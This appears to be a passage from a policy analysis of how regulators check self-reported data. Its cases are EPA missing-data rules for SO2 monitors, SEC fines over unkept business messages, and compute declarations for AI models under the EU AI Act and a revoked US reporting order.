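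Suppose a coal unit without a scrubber emits two tons of SO2 an hour at its usual concentration of 400 parts per million (ppm). Its SO2 monitor fails for ten hours, while the gas flow stays constant. The readings just before and after the gap are both 400 ppm. In the previous 720 hours of valid data, 95 percent of readings were at or below 520 ppm and the highest was 700. The highest concentration the unit could produce is 2,000 ppm. The current rule, in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, gives these results:

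| Monitor availability | Substitute value for a ten-hour gap | Concentration | Tons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after | 400 ppm | 20 |
| 90% to below 95% | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average above if higher | 520 ppm | 26 |
| 80% to below 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | 700 ppm | 35 |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the unit could produce | 2,000 ppm | 100 |

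The unit probably emitted about 20 tons in each case. At $100 per allowance, the gap costs the owner of the most reliable monitor nothing extra, but the owner of the least reliable one must spend another $8,000 on allowances. A thousand missing hours at that rate would cost $800,000, so repairing the monitor would probably be cheaper.

Even with a reliable monitor, a plant must fill a gap of more than 24 hours with at least the 90th percentile of recent readings, rather than the ordinary value. If that percentile were 480 ppm, a 30-hour gap would add 72 tons to the plant's total instead of 60. For a monitor with availability between 90 and 95 percent, the stricter rule applies to gaps of more than eight hours.

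The rule is lenient towards short gaps because honest plants have them too. The owner of a reliable monitor could abuse this by switching it off during a few unusually dirty hours and reporting the average of the cleaner hours on either side. Doing so repeatedly would lower the monitor's availability and make later gaps more expensive. Turning off a scrubber could multiply emissions, so owners of plants with scrubbers must also have operating data showing that the scrubber worked during the gap. Without that evidence, the plant must report the highest concentration the unit could produce. Since 2008, plants with the evidence have been able to use lower substitute values when monitor availability is below 90 percent.

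A high default puts the burden of proof on the plant. The plant must report 100 tons for a gap unless it has valid measurements, and the EPA does not have to show that the plant emitted that much.

### A penalty set by formula

At the end of each year, plants have 60 days to obtain any allowances they lack. The EPA then compares each plant's emissions with its allowances, a process that EPA's *Acid Rain Program* calls annual reconciliation. A plant with too few allowances owes

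penalty = excess tons × $2,000 × inflation factor

The inflation factor reflects the rise in consumer prices since August 1989. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets the factor for 2026 at 2.6001, which makes the penalty $5,200 a ton, up from $5,053 for 2025. The plant must also surrender future allowances to cover the shortfall, so it cannot pay the fine instead of making up for the excess pollution. A plant that was 100 tons short in 2026 would owe $520,000 and 100 allowances.

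A plant that exceeds its limit must pay the penalty "without demand", so the EPA does not have to decide whether the breach deserves a fine. The FDA has had to decide this for every sponsor with missing trial results, and it has never imposed a fine. Gujarat's regulator often had to choose between sending a letter and closing a factory, but the American penalty rises with the excess, from $5,200 for one ton over the limit to $5.2 million for a thousand tons. This is possible because excess emissions can be counted, and a legislature would find it harder to write such a formula for a misleading account of how a company manages risk.

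For these plants, the cost of complying in the deterrence inequality is the price of an allowance, which averaged about $68 at the EPA's March 1996 auction (Burtraw and Swift 1996, *A New Standard of Performance*). A plant that failed to cover a ton faced a fine of $2,000, before any adjustment for inflation, and the loss of an allowance worth about $68. A self-interested owner would therefore have complied if the combined chance of detection and punishment was above about 3 percent. For a plant that reported honestly, that chance was close to 100 percent, because its own data showed the shortfall.

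The formula for the automatic fine counts only the tons that the EPA knows about, so the fine does not deter a plant from falsifying its readings unless the tests, data checks and inspections are likely to expose the falsification.

### How much the compliance rate proves

Burtraw and Swift report virtually 100 percent compliance in 1995, the first year, with little enforcement action. EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) states that 100 percent of plants had enough allowances for 2022. This record is much better than that of clinical trials.

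But the EPA calculates this rate by comparing allowances with *reported* emissions. If a plant reported half of its SO2 and held allowances for that half, it would count as compliant. The rate therefore shows that plants report emissions and hold enough allowances to cover what they report, but confidence that the reports are accurate has to come from testing and auditing the monitors.

Compliance was also cheap. Some analysts had expected allowances to cost $750 each, but by 1996 they cost less than $100, largely because railways had cut the price of bringing low-sulphur coal from the western United States. Plants in the first phase emitted 5.3 million tons in 1995 and were allowed 8.7 million. Burtraw and Swift credit the penalty system with the near-perfect compliance, and the threat of a fine may well have made plants careful to hold enough allowances. But with so many spare allowances,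 few owners had much reason to cheat. When an allowance cost $68, a plant that hid 1,000 tons of emissions would have saved only $68,000.

The 2022 figure is even weaker evidence of deterrence. According to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024), power plants emitted 852,000 tons of SO2 that year, 93 percent less than in 1995. The Acid Rain Program permits allowances for 8.95 million tons a year, more than ten times that amount. Plants must also meet other, more recent limits, so the programme did not cause the whole fall in emissions. Burtraw and Swift cite the economists Ellerman and Montero, who found that cheaper western coal would have produced part of the reduction even in the early years without the programme.

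The programme needed few officials. Burtraw and Swift describe a "very small regulatory staff", and EPA's *Lessons Learned* claims that cap and trade takes fewer administrative resources than traditional regulation if the programme stays simple. But the number of federal staff understates the work involved, because plants pay for the monitors and most of the testing, and state and local inspectors do most of the field audits. Burtraw and Swift expected that this kind of regulation might take more resources for monitoring but have lower administrative and legal costs. A regulator that copied the small central office without these other arrangements would have little basis for trusting the large amount of data it collected.

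### Chinese monitors and satellite readings

China also requires continuous monitors at its coal plants, and its experience shows that installing them is not enough. In July 2014 it tightened the limits on SO2 concentrations at existing plants, with the strictest limits in "key regions", which include many of its most populous and polluted areas. *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' own monitor data with satellite measurements of SO2 in the surrounding air.

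The monitors recorded a fall of about 14 percent in average concentrations after the deadline. Outside the key regions, where the new limits were easier to meet, satellite readings changed broadly in line with the monitor data. In the key regions, where plants had the most to gain from false data, the monitors also recorded large reductions, but the satellite readings showed no corresponding change.

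Falsification is a plausible explanation, but satellite data cannot prove it. A satellite measures SO2 in a column of air that may also contain gas from factories and homes, and its readings are noisy. A plant could also have cut the SO2 concentration in its chimney but run for more hours, so its total emissions might not have fallen. Noise alone is a less convincing explanation because the satellite data matched the monitors elsewhere. However, other sources of SO2 may have obscured the changes more in industrial areas.

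The Chinese limits applied to concentration, while the American programme charges for tons, so diluted smoke is a smaller problem in the United States. But American owners also control their instruments between tests, and a company could keep a monitor running while making it read low. The missing-data rule would not prevent this, because no data would be missing. A regulator can make such manipulation harder by comparing the readings with evidence that the plant does not control, as Karplus and colleagues did. Satellite data are too imprecise to settle a plant's account to the nearest ton, but inspectors can use them to decide where to look.

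### Cleaner air on monitored days

Under the Clean Air Act, state and local agencies measure fine particles in outdoor air to determine whether an area meets federal standards. Many of their monitors have taken a sample only once every six days, on dates that the EPA publishes in advance, so the days without measurement are predictable.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to compare air quality near monitors that sample every sixth day, on sampling days and on the days between. Particle pollution was about 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. Sampling falls on different days of the week, so quieter weekends cannot explain the difference. The gap was larger when pollution was high and an area was at greater risk of breaking the standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some of them helped coordinate the temporary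 reductions.

An average difference of 1.6 percent is small, and most of the pollution these monitors missed would have occurred anyway. The difference matters more in an area close to the legal limit, where slightly cleaner air on the sampling days could turn a violation into a pass. The finding concerns outdoor monitors that public agencies run, so it is not evidence of cheating at power plants with continuous monitors, but it supports the Acid Rain Program's requirement for data from every operating hour. An agency that can afford only occasional measurements could reduce the problem by keeping the dates secret, as the researchers in Gujarat did with their return visits.

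### What made the American case easier

The EPA had to supervise about 2,000 large, stationary units, while Gujarat's regulator had about 20,000 plants and far fewer resources. A monitoring system costs little compared with a power station, but it could be too expensive for a small factory. Even the EPA exempted the smallest emitters from continuous monitoring.

The monitoring program also had to measure only one physical quantity, by an agreed method. A ton of SO2 is the same at every plant, and the sulphur comes from the fuel, so an auditor can compare reported emissions with the sulphur in the coal a plant bought, minus what its scrubber removed. Two honest teams may still get slightly different readings, but they do not have to decide what counts as pollution.

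Plant owners had their own reasons to keep good records. They could lose allowances if a monitor broke, and accurate monitors needed fewer tests. Congress had given existing plants their allowances for free, and those allowances would lose value if other plants could hide emissions instead of buying allowances. Owners with allowances to sell therefore benefited from honest reporting by others, although each could still gain by under-reporting their own emissions.

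The missing-data rule can be used elsewhere if the regulator knows the highest possible value for a missing record. A boiler can produce only so much SO2 in an hour, and an inspector reconciling chip-hours could assume that every installed chip ran throughout a gap in the log. Incident reports have no such maximum, so if a company files none for a year, a regulator cannot reasonably fill in a worst-case number and has to look for evidence of unreported incidents.

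## Fines for unkept business messages at US financial firms

Since late 2021, American regulators have fined financial firms more than $3 billion for failing to keep business messages, such as texts that bankers sent from personal phones, without having to prove that any investor lost money. They have done so even though a text sent from a personal phone leaves no gap in the bank's archive. By contrast, when a power plant's monitor fails, the plant's records show which hours are missing, and the plant has to fill in a number for them.

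### What firms must keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has had record-keeping rules since the 1930s. Two of them apply to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-3 lists records that a firm must create, such as a daily record of every purchase and sale. Rule 17a-4 sets out which records the firm must keep and for how long. About 3,298 broker-dealers were active in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025).

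Under Rule 17a-4, a broker must keep every communication it sends or receives that relates to its "business as such". Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching* puts the minimum period at three years and says the messages must be easily accessible for the first two. Investment advisers are under a separate rule and must generally keep their records for five years. Staff may do business on their own phones if the firm allows it, but the firm must still keep the messages.

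Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* points out that the phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961 and that the SEC has never defined it. A broker clearly must keep a text agreeing on the price of a bond with a client, but it is less clear whether he must keep one telling the client he is running late.

### Storage that reveals changes

For 25 years, brokers that kept electronic records had to use "write once, read many" storage, which prevents anyone from altering or erasing a saved file. In October 2022 the SEC also allowed systems with an audit trail, from which a broker can recreate an original record after someone has changed or deleted it (SEC, *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*). The broker must also be able to recreate the versions in between (Goodwin, *SEC Revamps Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements; "Audit Trail"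 Alternative Replaces "WORM" Format*, 2022).

If a clerk changes a sale in a finished daily record from 1,000 shares to 100, and later to 10, an examiner must be able to see all three figures. The audit trail does not have to capture every update made during the day, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). Under either option, the system must automatically check that records are complete, but it can check only the records that reach it.

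Firms can also lose messages they have archived. JPMorgan deleted about 47 million messages from about 8,700 mailboxes, all dating from the first four months of 2018, according to an SEC order of June 2023 in NYU's enforcement database. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Penalizes JPMorgan for Deleting Electronic Communications* describes the deletion as inadvertent and the result of a vendor's error. The SEC could count the deleted messages, but it had no comparable figure for the messages that the bank's employees had sent on WhatsApp.

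### How investigators found the missing messages

According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), employees of JPMorgan's broker-dealer often discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm kept none of these messages. Employees did not hide the practice from one another, and managing directors who were supposed to enforce the firm's policy also used these channels. When SEC staff working on other cases subpoenaed or requested evidence, the firm frequently did not search employees' own devices, so the staff received some evidence late and some not at all.

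In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep business messages and to supervise staff. It paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures and swaps (CFTC, 2021). The firm admitted the facts, acknowledged to the SEC that it had broken the law, and agreed to hire a consultant to review how it retained messages from personal devices. The SEC did not have to show that the missing messages concealed fraud, which would have been difficult without them.

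Someone who reads only a firm's archive may not notice that messages are missing. But every conversation has at least two participants, so a message the firm failed to keep may still be on someone else's phone, and an opponent in a legal dispute has a strong reason to demand it.

The broker Benjamin Edwards paid a $750,000 fine in 2026 after an arbitration case over its recruitment of staff from another firm. The case ended in an $18.2 million award, and Benjamin Edwards was sanctioned twice along the way for not producing documents, including some of its text messages. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit body that oversees brokers alongside the SEC, then looked into the award and found that the firm had banned business texting but had no procedure for checking whether staff obeyed.

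Employees can also destroy messages after an investigator asks for them. In February 2021 the CFTC charged a trader named Gorman with misleading its staff about messages he had deleted from a personal device, even though the staff had asked that the messages be preserved. The CFTC cites his case alongside JPMorgan's.

### Ninety-five cases

After the JPMorgan case, the SEC began investigating other firms. In September 2022 the CFTC ordered 11 financial institutions to pay a total of over $710 million, and all 11 admitted the facts (CFTC, 2022). From its 2022 fiscal year onwards, the SEC brought 95 actions over unkept messages and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, an average of about $24 million per action. Those totals come from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which reprints the agency's own account. Adding only the CFTC's fines on JPMorgan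 and the 11 institutions brings total penalties to about $3.1 billion.

Sources differ on how many firms were fined. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Working to Modify Firms' SEC Texting Settlements* (2025) says 77 settled with the SEC from 2021 through 2024, while Simpson Thacher's *SEC Denies Motions Challenging Settlement Terms for Off-Channel Communications* (2025) mentions more than 50 firms and nearly $3 billion in fines. One source may count a banking group once while another counts each subsidiary, and some totals may include other agencies' fines.

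Even 77 firms would be little more than 2 percent of the number of registered brokers, and some may have been advisers rather than brokers. But they included some of the largest firms in the industry, so the cases affected a much bigger share of the industry's business. Large firms evidently faced a high chance of a fine once a violation was detected, unlike sponsors of clinical trials.

The settlements also created years of work. Sixteen firms that settled in 2023 and 2024 had to hire an outside consultant for two years, report to the SEC for two years on how they disciplined employees over unkept messages, and accept closer FINRA supervision for six years. When the firms later asked for easier terms, they asked to drop these obligations but not to lower the fines. The obligations may have been the heavier burden, or the firms may have thought they had no chance of getting money back.

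### Leniency for firms that came forward

When the SEC announced the JPMorgan settlement, it urged other firms to report their own failures before it found them, and gave an email address to use. Under the self-reporting inequality, whether a firm reports itself depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Suppose it would pay $20 million if caught and $5 million if it confessed. If it thinks the chance of being caught is 10 percent, it expects to pay $2 million on average by staying silent, so it doesn't confess. If a run of cases against competitors raises its estimate to 60 percent, the expected fine rises to $12 million, so it confesses. The fines may therefore have made the offer of leniency more attractive, even to firms the SEC had not yet contacted.

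The SEC says that in fiscal 2025 some firms and individuals who reported themselves, cooperated or fixed their problems received smaller penalties or avoided charges. Its account of that year's results does not give the size of the reductions, and the example it cites of a reduced penalty concerns reports of suspicious activity, not messages. Mondaq says only that reporting to FINRA may lower a fine. With so little detail, a firm's lawyers would find it hard to judge whether the firm would do better to report a violation or stay silent.

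Firms that waited until January 2025 to settle got easier terms than those that had settled earlier. One had to conduct only an internal audit instead of hiring a consultant. Sixteen of the earlier firms, including Ameriprise, LPL and Raymond James according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Bid to Modify 16 Firms' Texting Fine Orders* (2025), asked for the same treatment. The SEC refused in April 2025. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because she thought the agency was treating the 16 firms unfairly compared with those that had settled later.

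In June the SEC rejected requests from two more firms, Perella Weinberg and Kroll, to modify their settlements. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Requests to Modify More Texting Settlements* (2025) quotes the SEC's view that better terms for later parties were "not a compelling circumstance". The SEC had a practical reason to refuse, since no settlement would be final if every later settlement could reopen it. But its decision left firms that settled early worse off than those that had held out.

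### Were the fines justified?

In April 2026, under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC said that the cases had identified no direct harm to investors and had produced no benefit for them. It called the cases a misallocation of resources and accused its previous leaders of putting the number of cases ahead of protecting investors.

Lawyers for the industry also object to how the SEC applied the rule. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* describes the SEC's reading of which records the rule covered, including text messages, as expansive. Large firms complain that they cannot comply perfectly. If a firm has 10,000 employees and each breaks the rule on one working day in a thousand, the firm averages ten breaches a day. It cannot read every private phone or stop a client from texting a banker's personal number.

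This argument is weaker for the firms whose conduct is best documented. JPMorgan's employees, including supervisors, used unapproved channels for almost three years, and Benjamin Edwards did not monitor compliance with its ban on them at all. Unlike these two, some of the other firms may have been well run and had only a few stray texts.

The claim that nobody suffered is also hard to assess. In 2021 the SEC said that JPMorgan's failures had hindered several SEC investigations. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, recalled that traders had used unofficial channels in the foreign exchange scandal of 2013. Missing evidence hurts investors indirectly, when an investigator drops a case or never discovers it, and nobody can count those cases afterwards. The fact that the SEC identified no direct harm is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

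A small fine would also encourage dishonest traders to use channels that the firm does not record, if it were lower than the penalty for what their messages would reveal. Most employees who used WhatsApp were probably just replying to clients in the most convenient way, but a regulator cannot tell them from the dishonest ones without the messages. This justifies punishing missing records without proof of further harm, but there is no evidence that an average fine of $5 million would have worked less well than the actual average of $24 million.

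### The change of policy

The SEC has kept the duty but plans to narrow it. Its July 2026 agenda scheduled proposals for October to change the record-keeping rules for brokers and advisers, and Sidley reports that the agency labelled both "deregulatory". The proposal for brokers would clarify the phrase "business as such", and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC's 2026 Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) connects it to the earlier cases over messages. The proposal for advisers appears to have missed its October date. *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reports that the SEC told the White House on 30 November that it could soon propose an update to reduce "compliance burdens".

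The SEC's settlements have also become less demanding. Reed Smith's *SEC Enforcement Newsletter Q2 2026* (2026) finds that the agency now often accepts a firm's promise to fix a problem where it would once have required an independent consultant. National Law Review's *A Major Change in SEC Enforcement Settlements* explains that in May 2026 the SEC stopped making firms promise not to deny its allegations in public, although it can still negotiate for admissions like JPMorgan's.

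As the title of Sullivan's *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (2026) indicates, FINRA has not changed course in the same way. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, said in 2025 that the extra supervision triggered by the SEC's settlements had become a heavy burden for firms. But FINRA fined Benjamin Edwards after the SEC had turned against such cases. Brokers therefore still face some risk of punishment, though probably a smaller one than in 2023.

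A clear definition would help honest firms and examiners know what belongs in the archive. But if the SEC exempted all texts on personal phones, people could avoid leaving a record by using those phones for business messages.

### Comparing the archive with other evidence

Nobody appears to have measured whether employees now send fewer unrecorded messages. Firms did change their procedures; Benjamin Edwards, for example, improved its training and monitoring in 2023. But traders can keep texting after their firm rewrites its policy. If a firm's archive grows, staff may have moved from WhatsApp to an approved app, or they may just be sending more messages. A rise in reported employee discipline could likewise mean either more breaches or a more thorough search for them. A fall in SEC cases since early 2025 would be weak evidence of better compliance, since the agency no longer wants to bring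 them.

A regulator could get a better estimate from clients. It could pick 200 at random, ask each for a week of messages with their broker, and look for them in the firm's archive. If messages were missing for 30 of the clients, the rate would be 15 percent, and the regulator could repeat the exercise a year later to see whether it had changed. Some clients would refuse, perhaps including those with the most to hide, so the true rate could be higher.

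Examiners can also use trading records to look for missing messages without inspecting private phones. If a broker's daily record shows a large bond sale to a client, but the archive contains no message or call between them that week, an examiner can ask how they agreed on the price. Comparing the archives of two firms that trade with each other is less reliable, because a WhatsApp conversation between their traders would be missing from both archives, which would still match.

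An AI developer's logs have the same weakness, whether it keeps them for its own use or because the EU's AI Act requires them. Tamper-evident storage can show that nobody edited the log of a training run. But if an engineer starts a run on machines not connected to the logging system, an inspector will find it only through other evidence, such as a cloud provider's invoice or a data centre's electricity use.

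## Declaring how much compute trained a model

The European Union, California and, briefly, the US federal government have used the amount of computing that goes into a model to decide which developers must report. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Developers do the counting themselves, so they determine whether they have passed the threshold. An inspector has some chance of checking their count, because training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, which leaves traces outside the developer's own logs.

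### Why laws count operations

A law aimed at the most capable models needs a way to identify them before anyone has used them. Developers reserve chips well before training starts, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take long before they know what it can do.

Compute also combines a model's number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) with its amount of training data, which developers of language models measure in tokens (words or parts of words). Increasing either tends to make a model more capable, and doubling either roughly doubles the compute, so a legislature can set one threshold instead of two. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers can estimate compute fairly easily, although it is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

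### Two ways to count

The first method starts from the model's design. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. That gives

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 405B is about this size, and Austria's regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

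The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Other models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their developers should count only the ones used. If a model had 400 billion parameters but used 40 billion per token, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24. An outsider who knew only the model's advertised size would overestimate its compute tenfold.

The second method starts from the hardware:

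compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips for 66 days, which is about 5.7 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and utilisation is 40 percent. The total is

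16,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (5.7 × 10^6) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The peak speed in the formula has to match the number format the developer used in training. Many chips run about twice as fast at lower precision, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trained at low precision but entered the higher-precision speed would report about half its true total.

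### Checking one count against the other

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, the example developer's chips could have performed 9.0 × 10^25 operations in 66 days, so to report a figure under the threshold, the developer would have to claim a utilisation below about 11 percent. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its worked examples. A badly run cluster might manage only 11 percent, but a company that pays for 16,000 chips would normally notice and fix this, so an inspector could reasonably ask for records of the problem.

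The developer might instead claim that the chips spent most of their time on other work. In the example, about 7.0 million of the 25.3 million chip-hours are enough to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. The developer would therefore have to attribute the other 18.3 million to uses such as experiments or answering customers' questions. These are ordinary uses of chips, so the inspector would need records of individual jobs, preferably including some from a cloud provider.

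The first method is easier to falsify. If the developer publishes the model, anyone can count its parameters, but outsiders can't see how many tokens it was trained on. A developer with a 400-billion-parameter model could get under the threshold by claiming 4.1 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and the claim would look plausible. For closed models, outsiders usually know neither number. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses published third-party estimates of training compute to determine which countries host a frontier developer. These estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below California's threshold of 10^26.

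Honest counts by the two methods can also differ. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If a developer recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, but the Commission doesn't require developers to count the extra two. The figure from hardware logs would then be about a third higher than the declared one. Crashes and restarts widen the gap too. An inspector should expect the hardware figure to be somewhat higher, but would have reason to investigate if it were three times as high.

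The Commission lets developers choose either method. A regulator that asked for both would get a useful check with little extra effort, because a developer that lied about how many tokens it used in training would also have to falsify its figures for chip use to match.

### The European threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act classes such models as posing systemic risk. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

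The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. It makes exceptions for specialised models, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so a notice can fall due before the model is finished. In the notice, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it reached that figure. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring its compute, because later training could push the total over.

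A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its compute. The developer bears the burden of proof, as American power plants with missing data do, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. But the Commission may not know about an undeclared training run. If it finds one, it can classify the model itself and fine the developer for failing to notify it.

The Commission's guidelines also specify which computing counts towards the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but do not bind developers or courts.

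| What the computing was for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Experiments that improved only the staff's knowledge | No |
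| Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learned | No |
| Training a separate model that scores this one's answers | No |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to pick the best ten.

Each exclusion is defensible. For instance, a developer that had to count its tests might run fewer of them. But together the exclusions give a dishonest developer several ways to mislabel chip-hours it doesn't want to declare. The line between a failed experiment and an early stage of training is also unclear in practice, and the developer is the first to decide how to classify the work.

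Developers' estimates can be off by up to 30 percent of the figure they report and still comply. A developer could report 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, when the true total was almost 1.3 × 10^25. The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, and a developer must believe its estimate, but an inspector would struggle to prove bad faith over a gap of this size. The margin does not excuse the developer in the worked example, whose true total is 3.6 times the threshold.

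As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large at present. A company could change a model's behaviour considerably without having to give notice, if the change needed little compute.

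### Notifications and an ageing number

The duty to notify took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could impose fines for breaking it from August 2026. It is hard to tell how well developers have complied, because no count of notifications appears to have become public by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, has received information from developers and held technical discussions with them since 2025, but it does not give the number of notifications.

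A count of declared models would mean little without an independent estimate of how many models passed the threshold. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If that list were meant to be complete, researchers could check it for missing large models, as they check the clinical trials register for missing results.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the compute threshold within months. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but the Commission had made no commitment. In July the EU amended the AI Act to postpone several duties, but not those for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).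 The threshold still appears to be 10^25, although the Commission can change it by secondary legislation without reopening the Act.

Covering more developers also gives the enforcer more work. An AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger developers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026). The office could not yet compel them to do so. It sent its first formal requests for information in August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

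### The American reporting order

The United States tried earlier to collect similar information, about hardware as well as models. In October 2023, Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI safety directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the finished model's parameters, explain how they protected the training process and the parameters, and give the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

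In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as likely developers. It then proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, which the Federal Register (2024) printed. The rule would have applied to

- any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and
- any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and internal network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

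The bureau planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with a much lower threshold of 10^23. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the main thresholds at the time.

The two thresholds are reasonably well matched. A cluster at the cluster threshold would contain about 101,000 chips of the kind in the worked example, and at 40 percent utilisation it could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. Officials could have checked what a company said it had trained against the hardware it had declared. But this check would have missed slower runs on smaller clusters. The 16,000 chips in the example are well below the cluster threshold, yet they could perform 10^26 operations in about six months. For such a run, the bureau would have depended on the company's own notice.

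Companies would have sent a notice each quarter covering everything they planned for the next six months. A company that planned in April to start a large training run in September would have had to declare it by 15 April. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, with 30 days to answer. A company that had filed once but had nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. That requirement is useful because the bureau would have noticed if a known developer stopped filing.

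The American threshold applied to a training run, while the European one applies to all the compute that went into a model. The American proposal defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but it did not explicitly require companies to add up successive runs. A company that trained a model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each might have argued that neither stage was reportable.

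### Legal basis, burden and secrecy

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can prepare American industry to supply the country's defence. The Act lets the president demand reports and records and inspect a company's books and premises, including for studies of whether industry can meet defence needs. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment would want to build advanced AI into their products, so the government had to know which models existed and whether they were safe and reliable.

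This gave the bureau verification powers without a new vote in Congress. But the Act is mainly about industrial supply, while the proposal was also a way to monitor dangerous capabilities. A company challenging the rule in court could have argued that permanent quarterly safety reporting goes beyond a study of industry.

Companies commonly object that such duties take too much work and expose their secrets. The objection about work is weak here if the bureau's estimate was even roughly right. The bureau expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. By comparison, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on the hardware in the example, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. But the estimate was the bureau's own, and answering its follow-up questions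 could have taken much longer than preparing the notices.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. A spy who broke into the government's files would have found companies' plans six months ahead, where their clusters were and how they protected their models from theft. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on collecting and storing it, but its draft had companies send their first notices by email. The Defense Production Act requires the government to keep such reports confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. That protects companies, but it would have prevented outsiders from helping officials spot false declarations.

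### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about four months after the bureau published its proposal. The bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule, so companies never had to send a quarterly notice. The only information the government is known to have collected under section 4.2 came from the January 2024 survey.

The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, and an older executive order gave the bureau authority to survey industry. The bureau could in principle have continued, but it was no longer instructed to, and it worked for a president who had rejected the policy.

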